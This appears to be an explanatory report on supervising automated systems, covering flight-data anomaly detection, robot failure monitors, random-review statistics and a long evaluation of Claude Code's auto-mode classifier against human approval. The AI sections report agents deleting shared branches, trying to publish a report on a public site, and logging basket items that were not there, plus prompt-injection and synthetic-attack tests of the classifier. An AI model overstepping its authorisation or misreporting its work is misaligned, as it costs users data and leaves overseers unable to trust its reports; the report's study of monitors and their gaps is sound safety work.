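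Exceedance detection found 729 flights with at least one exceedance of the most severe kind. The table shows how many of these flights were among the roughly 10 per cent of all flights that each anomaly detector flagged as most unusual.

| Method | Flights flagged | Flagged flights with a severe exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterAD | 2,539 | 220 (30 per cent of the 729) |
| MKAD | 2,483 | 86 (12 per cent) |
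| Random choice, for comparison | 2,500 | About 71 (10 per cent) |

MKAD did little better than a random choice, but this is less of a problem because exceedance detection already finds the listed faults and an airline would use an anomaly detector to find others. The two anomaly detectors agreed on only 955 flights, so what counts as unusual depends heavily on how a detector compares flights. Li (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, reports that a later version of ClusterAD, which scores each moment of the approach separately, flagged 70 per cent of the flights with severe exceedances.

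Both anomaly detectors flagged one flight that approached with too much energy. Its target speed was 140 knots, compared with 126 to 130 for most flights, and the engines stayed at high power until 3 miles before touchdown. The expert who reviewed it thought the crew might have misjudged the aircraft's energy, and that such an approach could send an aircraft off the end of a shorter runway. Exceedance detection recorded five minor deviations and classified the flight as normal.

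Another flight landed automatically in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, using one autopilot although the procedure required two. If that autopilot had failed near the ground, the crew could have lost the automatic landing. MKAD flagged the flight because only two of the 568 automatic landings used this configuration. Exceedance detection also flagged it, but for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting.

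The fixed limits also caught flights that both anomaly detectors missed. On one, the nose came up so fast at landing that the tail might have hit the runway, but the researchers had not given the detectors the pitch rate. Another was too fast at 1,000 and 500 feet, though not for long enough to make the whole approach look unusual.

An anomaly detector also fails to flag any mistake that enough people make. Das and colleagues give the example of pilots taking too long to lower the nose after the main wheels touch down, a fairly common mistake that can bring the nosewheel down hard. Retraining the detector on recent flights would make it treat bad habits as normal as they spread. Without retraining, it would raise false alarms whenever the airline changed its procedures.

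These detectors analyze recordings that an airline may collect from 15 minutes to several weeks after landing. They can help prevent future accidents, but they cannot alert anyone during the flight.

### Which unusual flights mattered

Li applied both versions of ClusterAD to 10,528 flights and set each to flag the most unusual 0.5 per cent. Together they flagged 88 flights, including 20 that both flagged. Li then chose 16 to represent the different patterns in the data. Because an unusual flight may be safe, Li asked four airline pilots, with 48,600 flying hours between them, whether each flight was abnormal and whether it was hazardous.

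All four pilots agreed that at least two of the 16 flights were hazardous. In one of these, the aircraft came in high and fast with its engines idling until 1.3 miles from touchdown. All four also agreed that at least two flights were normal. One had stood out only because the air pressure was high on a cold day. Another had flown an uncommon approach in strong wind, and one pilot praised that approach for saving fuel and reducing noise.

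The pilots disagreed about many of the other flights. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement about whether a flight was abnormal was 0.38 for flights that both versions had flagged. It was only 0.04 for flights that only the moment-by-moment version had flagged, often because of a brief spike in one reading. Some of the disagreement may come from the displays, since each pilot saw a given flight in a different graphical format.

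Li did not choose the 16 flights at random, so those flights cannot show what share of the 88 mattered. The pilots also saw no unflagged flights, and they might have found some hazards among those too. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much better the detector was than picking flights at random.

### What normal data cannot teach

Better algorithms and more data can reduce these misses, but only up to a point. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector that learns only from familiar inputs can recognise unfamiliar ones. Their standard requires a single algorithm to get arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible for its type of rule as it receives more familiar data, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can meet this standard without some restriction on what those inputs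 may be.

Suppose, for example, that a reading appears in 10 per cent of normal sessions, and in either 50 per cent of failures or only 1 per cent. If missing a failure is as bad as raising a false alarm, and failures are as common as normal sessions, the best rule flags the reading in the first case and ignores it in the second. But normal sessions are identical in both cases, so a detector trained only on them will follow the same rule in both and be wrong in one, however much normal data it has.

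The difficulty can remain even if normal and unfamiliar readings never have the same value. After a detector has seen 1,000 normal temperatures between 60 and 80 degrees, it still hasn't seen most exact values in that range. If it accepts all of these unseen values, it may miss a failure, but if it flags them all, it will raise false alarms constantly. It therefore has to assume something about how close a normal reading will be to one it has already seen.

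Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that separation alone isn't enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Detection does become learnable under that standard if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every normal one. Their method then essentially flags any input farther than that distance from all the training examples. It catches every unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the normal range.

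Covering that range may take a lot of data. If designers divide each of ten readings into ten steps, there are ten billion combinations. Real readings tend to move together, so most combinations never occur and a detector can work with far fewer examples. But nobody can be sure in advance that an unanticipated failure will fall outside the chosen distance.

Fang and colleagues' result rules out a universal guarantee, but detectors can still work well on particular problems. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the normal ones in subject and style, and recommends different algorithms for different situations.

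The theory also concerns unfamiliar inputs, which are not the same as failures. On the Royal Majesty, the difference between the two position estimates was zero, the most reassuring value possible. A detector that received only that difference would have found nothing unfamiliar.

### Robots that detect their own failures

Some of the latest tests involve robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that computes a failure score at each step from the model's internal activity. If the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The detector learns from both successful and failed attempts, so it is not purely an anomaly detector, but it is meant to detect failures in tasks it was not trained on.

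A single score may detect only some kinds of failure. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one detector did well when an unfamiliar situation made the robot move quickly and jerkily. Another did well when the robot kept retrying an action or fell back on a movement that didn't suit the scene, and its warnings were earlier but less accurate. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), also combines two methods. It uses statistics to detect erratic movement and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Some failures may involve neither erratic movement nor a lack of progress, and Sentinel isn't guaranteed to detect those that do.

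Detection delays are harder to measure than detection rates because most robot datasets record only whether a whole attempt succeeded. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore labels every moment of an attempt, counting failure from when the robot stops making meaningful progress.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of failure monitors on a physical robot with a human operator watching. On a stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. It fired a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, but the operator usually took about two seconds to react, so the monitor fired at roughly the moment the attempt went wrong. With only 11 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39 to 94 per cent, and the experiment's main monitors were not clearly better than chance.

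In a task with two cups, the monitor caught every attempt that failed at the second cup but none that failed at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. A test with only second-cup failures would have given the monitor a perfect score despite this gap in coverage.

### Unfamiliar hazards at sea

A vision-language model may recognise hazards that a ship's designers never considered, because it was trained on a wide range of images and text. For example, it may interpret a diver's flag as a sign that people are underwater, while ordinary navigation software may treat the flag as a small object to avoid. *Foundation models on the bridge* tested this idea on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire and a custom-made sign.

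Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with half the score for recognising the hazard and the rest for explaining why it mattered and suggesting a sensible response. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 averaged 0.87 in 30 seconds and did no better when it took 59 seconds. At 15 knots, a ship travels about 44 metres in 5.7 seconds and 230 metres in 30. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

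The weak answers were mostly about small objects that are easy to confuse with buoys. Across all the models, 64 per cent of answers about diver's flags and 30 per cent about people overboard were in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1.4 per cent for fires. The models also found it harder to choose what to do than to describe the scene. The best model picked a manoeuvre that human raters found acceptable in 68 per cent of scenes, while staying put would have been acceptable in 45 per cent.

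These results come from the stage after an alert. All 40 scenes contained a hazard, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured from them, and in five runs on the water a person raised the alert. In the full design, a fast detector compares the current camera image with past experience and calls the slower model when the scene looks unusual. The design depends on that detector, which has had only a small test.

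Even a good vision-language model mainly helps detect hazards that someone has already described. It can only detect what appears in its input, and a camera pointed at the sea would not show a loose antenna cable.

### Checking at random

Random checks can find failures that look normal to every detector, because a person reviews sessions whatever their scores. A session might be a flight, a watch or an hour of running. If a failure is present in a share q of sessions, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions include it at least once is:

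1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one session per 1,000, reviewers need to check about 2,300 randomly chosen sessions for a 90 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If they recognise only half the failures they see, they need to check about 4,600.

The number of failures that happen before anyone finds one may matter more. If reviewers check a random share s of all sessions and recognise a share r of the failures in them, they find one in every 1/(sr) failures on average. An operator who reviews 50 of 10,000 daily sessions and recognises every failure in them should therefore expect about 200 failures by the time reviewers find the first. The expected number is the same for common and rare failures, but rare ones take longer to reach it. Random review may be acceptable for a delivery robot that leaves parcels at the wrong door, but it is a poor defence against a failure that sinks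 a ship the first time it happens.

Reviewers can divide their time between randomly chosen sessions and the ones an anomaly detector scores as most unusual. Suppose they review 100 of the 10,000 sessions each day, and a new failure affects one session in 1,000.

| How they choose the 100 sessions | If the detector gives the failure a top score | If the detector cannot see the failure |
|---|---|---|
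| All by score | Found on the first day | Never found |
| 90 by score, 10 at random | Found on the first day | 90 per cent chance within about 230 days |
| All at random | 90 per cent chance within about 23 days | 90 per cent chance within about 23 days |

The mixed arrangement is a sensible default because it uses the detector without depending on it entirely. The random sample should come from sessions that produced no alert, since people already review the others. Reviewing this sample also provides the comparison missing from Li's study by showing how often unflagged sessions contain something serious.

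### Estimating what remains unseen

If reviewers find no failures in n sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the true failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3.

After 3,000 reviews that find no failures, failures could still affect up to one session in 1,000, or ten a day for an operator with 10,000 daily sessions. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures, this upper limit doubles to 6/n, where n is the number of sessions reviewed. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, the reviews put no limit on how often it occurs.

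When there have been incidents, Good-Turing estimation gives the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The method is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / incidents seen

Suppose an operator has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 kinds have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 per cent. This works because 30 of the 200 incidents would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The estimate is fairly rough. If another 15 kinds had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 22 per cent.

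If designers have built a trigger for every kind of failure on record, 15 per cent is also an estimate of u, the share of failures that are novel. Designers would otherwise have to guess u. The estimate is well below the 40 per cent break-even share in the earlier example of a trigger and a watcher.

The estimate will be too low if the record comes from the triggers themselves, because a log of alerts contains mostly the kinds of failure that somebody already built a trigger for, and few kinds will appear only once. Incidents found through random reviews or reports of harm are better evidence, although they still leave out silent failures that nobody recognises. The estimate also depends on how finely people classify incidents, since recording every fire as "fire" makes new kinds of failure seem rare.

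Both estimates assume that the next session resembles the earlier ones. A software update, a new route or a different crew can break that assumption. An operator who reviews 500 sessions a month and updates the software monthly can never use the rule of three to put the current version's failure rate below 0.6 per cent, because the count restarts with each release. Good-Turing estimation has the same problem, because old incidents contain no information about new kinds of failure that an update may introduce.

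A cautious operator can restart both counts after a major change and review more sessions for the first few weeks. Older records are still useful if the change affects only a small part of the system, but the operator would have to predict which parts it affects, and the designers failed at the same kind of prediction when they chose the triggers.

### What the extra checks cost

Random reviews find failures only after they happen. An independent sensor can raise an alert as a failure happens, and a scheduled check can find a lasting failure before it does more harm. The three methods also take very different amounts of staff time. Suppose a fleet has 100 machines, a review takes five minutes, a scheduled check takes two, and each new sensor produces one false alarm per 1,000 hours, which takes ten minutes to deal with.

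| Addition to the existing triggers | Staff time each day | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of 100 recorded sessions | 8.3 hours | Anything a reviewer recognises in the recordings |
| One independent sensor on each machine | 24 minutes, plus buying and maintaining 100 sensors | Failures that change what the sensor measures |
| A check on every machine every four hours | 20 hours | Lasting failures that the person checking recognises |

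The sensor uses by far the least staff time, but someone has to choose what it measures. It is most useful when it measures something important by a different physical method, as the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty did. A second GPS receiver on the same antenna cable would have added almost nothing.

Scheduled checks are expensive if people make them every four hours, but a less frequent schedule may be enough. If each check costs c, a lasting failure that the triggers miss occurs λ times an hour, and it does harm H for every hour it continues, the cost of checking every T hours is:

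cost per hour = c/T + λHT/2

Here T/2 is the average wait for the next check. The cost is lowest when T is √(2c/(λH)). For example, if the failure occurs once in 10,000 hours and each hour of it does as much harm as 50 checks cost, the best interval is 20 hours.

Nobody knows λ for a failure that nobody has imagined, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the failure is really four times as common as guessed, the best interval is 10 hours, but checking every 20 hours costs only 25 per cent more. This calculation suits a slow leak or a gradual drift, but not a failure that does all its harm within minutes, because no practical schedule would catch it in time.

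The formula also assumes that every check succeeds. If a person recognises the failure with probability r at each check, the average delay is T(1/r − 1/2). With checks every four hours and r at 50 per cent, the average delay is 6 hours. Doubling the number of checks cuts it to 3 hours, but teaching people to recognise every case cuts it to 2 hours without any extra checks. On Viking Sky, where the engineers did not know the minimum safe oil level, measuring the tanks more often would have helped little.

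A system can simply combine the two arrangements by calling a person when an alert sounds or when nobody has looked for 20 hours, whichever comes first. A visit after an alert resets the clock if the person carries out the full check. A heartbeat signal is a scheduled check that takes much less effort, but it detects only failures that stop the signal.

### Turning a find into a trigger

After finding a new kind of failure, reviewers can search stored records for earlier cases. Those cases show how common the failure is and give engineers examples to use in choosing a trigger's measurement and threshold. The engineers can then run the trigger on other recordings to estimate its hit rate and false-alarm rate before anyone relies on it.

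An airline could detect the high-energy approach by setting a combined limit on height and speed. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight is its height plus v²/2g, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Flying at 140 knots instead of 128 adds as much energy as 43 metres of extra height. An approach that is slightly high and slightly fast could therefore pass both separate limits but exceed the combined one. The airline would then no longer need an anomaly detector to find such flights.

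Reviewers' verdicts can also improve the detector. KBR, a contractor that works on flight data, calls expert reviews extremely costly but suggests using the verdicts to train the detector. Li proposes adding the verdicts to the baseline so that software can sort identical cases without another review.

This saves work but can create a new blind spot. For example, runway changes late in the approach are usually harmless, so a reviewer might tell the detector to ignore them. Li suggests investigating whether these changes make unstable approaches more likely, which would be harder if the detector no longer flagged them. It would be safer to give these flights a lower priority and keep reviewing a few at random.

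New triggers also add false alarms. If the operator with 200 incidents built a separate trigger for each of the 30 kinds of failure seen once, and each trigger fired independently in 0.1 per cent of normal sessions, about 3 per cent of sessions would produce at least one false alarm, or about 300 of every 10,000 sessions. One trigger on a consequence that many of the 30 kinds share would usually be better.

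Removing the causes of common failures avoids these false alarms, but it changes the mix of failures that remain. If engineers eliminated the kinds of failure responsible for 150 of the 200 incidents, incidents would be a quarter as frequent, but the chance that the next one is of a new kind would rise from 15 per cent to 60 per cent (30 of the remaining 50). That is above the 40 per cent break-even share, so a full-time watcher would now catch more of the remaining failures than the trigger would.

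## AI agents: approving every action or screening for risky ones

Software developers who use coding agents now choose between continuous and condition-triggered supervision. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, where one wrong command can erase a database. The developer can approve each action beforehand or rely on software to stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested both arrangements on the same commands and reported the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It used 1,053 testers, compared with eight navigators in the experiment on unattended bridges.

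### Ways to involve a person

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code can read files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

Many systems ask for approval only for some actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where an edit could change the agent's own permissions, and before submitting a workflow to run. Whether a system asks can also depend on the customer. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval before a hosted deployment, but *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) records that this prompt is off for enterprise organisations.

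An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, which only three of the six users noticed. Requests for help depend on the agent's own judgement, so they don't protect against wrong assumptions that the agent does not flag as uncertain.

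Some agents require the user to watch them on certain sites. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a watch mode for sensitive sites such as email, and paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This is much like requiring an officer on the bridge near the coast. Like a ship's watch alarm, however, it can confirm only that someone is there.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether each risky action can go ahead. Auto mode involves the user only when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent or when a fixed rule requires it.

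### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are fatigued, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of actions if one in 100 were harmful. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they have more reason to disagree about priorities when reviewing a plan than when reviewing a single command.

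By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without a classifier, these users would probably supervise the agent little or not at all.

Approval rates are also a poor basis for giving an agent more freedom. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses one practitioner's suggestion to do this once people approve about 95 per cent of an agent's proposals unchanged, and points out that no measurement supports the cutoff. Claude Code's users as a group already exceed that cutoff, whether or not they read the prompts. A more informative measure would be how often people later have to undo each kind of action they approved.

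### How auto mode decides

Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, identified the classifier as Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's general-purpose models. In August it became the default for individual and Team customers, and Anthropic has since extended the default to every plan. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user or the organisation can allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular actions. Anthropic recommends a rule of this kind for anything that must never run, because it takes effect before the classifier is involved. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
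2. Exempt actions go ahead. These are mostly actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working. Some files in that folder are protected, including the agent's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network access. It receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or, normally, the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read.
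4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. The user sees a notification but doesn't have to respond.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. An allowed action resets the first count but not the second. When the user approves a prompted action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. Withholding file contents keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from the classifier. But the classifier therefore lacks some useful evidence. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

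In the original design, the classifier first ran a quick check that leaned towards blocking, then checked more carefully any action it had flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the quick check alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of them.

After most of these false alarms, the agent retries without needing a person's attention. F in the threshold formula is therefore small, so the classifier can act on weaker evidence than an alarm that wakes an engineer would need. At 0.4 per cent, 5,000 screened actions would produce 20 false blocks on average. Unrelated false alarms will seldom be the reason a user is called back, although one misunderstanding could cause several false blocks together.

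The false-block rate of 0.4 per cent also makes it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks something. Anthropic cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a block, as evidence that auto mode was working. But if each session had about 26 actions, false blocks alone would produce a block in about 10 per cent of sessions.

In one case inside the company, the design worked well. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to choose what to do next.

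In some automated runs, however, nobody is there to ask. The original design ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Under the current rules, the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. The original design was more cautious, because repeated blocks are a reason for someone to check the run. Auto mode, which turns on the classifier, also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, and this weakens another trigger for human supervision.

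### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August study, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially prepared environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

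The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Perhaps the missed commands were also harder for people to recognise. If both the testers and the classifier had reviewed every command, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

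The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This decline is much steeper than in most of the watchkeeping experiments, but part of it may reflect differences between testers, since people who click through prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner.

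These figures may not apply directly to working developers. The company was testing its own product. The testers had no project at stake, whereas a developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt and knows which files matter. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which makes them the most likely to be covered by a list of forbidden actions. The company doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the 89 per cent may rest on far fewer than 1,053 distinct decisions by the classifier.

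The study also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent makes excessive blocking unlikely, though it comes from an older version and different work.

Even so, these objections could not easily reverse a gap this large. If real developers caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 41 per cent of them. The classifier is almost certainly the better safeguard against plainly dangerous commands in routine work.

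### What flagged sessions leave out

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026 among customers who had agreed to share their data. An AI model reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, grading the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

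These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either arrangement leads to harm. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flags 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones, perhaps because agents do more in auto mode. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would cause more harm despite its lower published rate.

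Neither percentage includes harm that the safety system failed to flag. If the classifier and the safety system had both missed another 100 harmful sessions in auto mode, that mode's figure would still be 2.4 per cent. To estimate how many harmful sessions went unflagged, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode. They would also need to allow for differences between users, since people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

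Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After the developer strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks the developer had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the known examples, though Apollo supplied both sets of attacks and they may have been similar.

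The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average when those models ran without permission checks. These results are good evidence that the models themselves resist prompt injection, but very little evidence about the classifier, since almost no attacks succeeded without it.

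### When the instructions are unclear

In Anthropic's log of past incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The deletion command was ordinary, and whether it was acceptable depended on what the user had authorised.

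In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 tasks with this sort of ambiguity. The user's aim was clear in each, but the instructions left open what the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0 per cent of the unauthorised ones (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

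The classifier missed so many unauthorised actions partly because it never screened file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. But it also missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it did screen. Together, this figure and the overall miss rate imply that of every 100 unauthorised actions, the classifier never screened about 36, screened and allowed 45, and stopped 19. If it had screened file edits equally well, it would still have missed about 70 per cent of unauthorised actions.

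The classifier blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised actions it screened and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. In these tasks, the classifier was no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart, so moving its threshold would not have helped.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first evaluation: 52 actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% | 0.4% (of 10,000 other actions) |
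| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% (of those screened) |
| Anthropic's August study: 1,053 prompts with a plainly dangerous command | 11% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 17 per cent to different workloads, and do not consider the two contradictory. The 17 per cent comes from 52 actions that Anthropic selected because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, although Ji and colleagues' abstract describes it as a result on production traffic. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The selection also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

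Both evaluations point to the same weakness in judging what the user has authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The ambiguous tasks focus on this judgement, whereas the August commands barely required it.

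How well auto mode performs overall therefore depends on how often real work is ambiguous. If a share a of dangerous actions resembles those in the ambiguous tasks and the rest resemble the August commands, the share missed is:

0.81a + 0.11(1 − a)

This gives 18 per cent when a is 10 per cent and 46 per cent when a is 50 per cent. The calculation combines two versions of the product, so it only illustrates how much the mix matters.

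Ambiguous cases are also where asking the user should help most, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to infer it. The August study didn't test whether users would answer carefully in such cases, because its testers faced only plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledged at the outset that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

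### Changes since the April test

Later versions of Claude Code block many more kinds of action. Anthropic lists additions such as disabling security tests, merging code that no human has approved, and deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. Another rule blocks deletions when the classifier can't tell from its input what would be deleted, until the user or the agent states the exact target. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, now does the checking by default.

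Some rules have loosened. Early versions blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but current ones normally allow it. Edits in the working folder still skip the classifier unless they touch protected files, but the classifier now checks for certain harmful effects when the agent records those edits or sends them elsewhere. Like a depth alarm, this check can catch a mistake at a later stage without identifying how it began.

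The April figures therefore do not describe the current product. The list of rules has grown much like an engine room's list of alarms, but the classifier also has a general instruction to stop anything that goes beyond the user's request. Because it is a language model, it can apply that instruction to an action nobody listed. The ambiguous tasks tested this ability, and the classifier did badly. Adding specific rules probably improves performance on the kinds of failure they name, but it may not improve the classifier's judgement about failures they don't cover.

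### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving individual actions and step in when they see a problem. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

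Someone who has approved every step has less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. The rise suggests that some users keep watching after they stop approving each step, but it doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt when they needed to. People who keep using a coding agent for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other beginners at the start.

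Users can interrupt an agent effectively only while they are watching it, and many want an agent so that they can do something else. Eight of the 12 people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed using Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running and come back later. They would then have to judge the work from its trace, which records what the agent did and why in text descriptions and screenshots.

### What people check afterwards

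Participants in that first study found the traces long and repetitive and disliked them. Many looked at the final answer and checked further only if something seemed wrong. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with the wrong result. In one, a participant ordering a pizza added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

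In a second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the type of summary may not explain the whole gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the sequence of steps more clearly than how well each step was carried out, so a reader can miss a badly executed step in a sensible sequence.

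In the third study, 12 new participants used an improved display that listed each requirement and assumption and linked them to evidence in the trace. Each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers they judged were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
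| Average time when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers accepted follow from the published averages. The new display seems to have made reviewers faster, and more confident when they were wrong, without helping them reject more wrong answers. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly explain.

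Participants tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The display could also mislead them, because the researchers prepared its annotations from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed it as complete. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same weakness. Participants' best independent check was to open the original websites in a browser, but several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

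### Skills that supervision depends on

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents erode the skills of the people who oversee them. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial operators in 1983, but the loss of skill may matter more with a coding agent, because reviewing its work requires much the same knowledge as doing it. A developer who rarely writes commands has fewer chances to learn to recognize dangerous ones.

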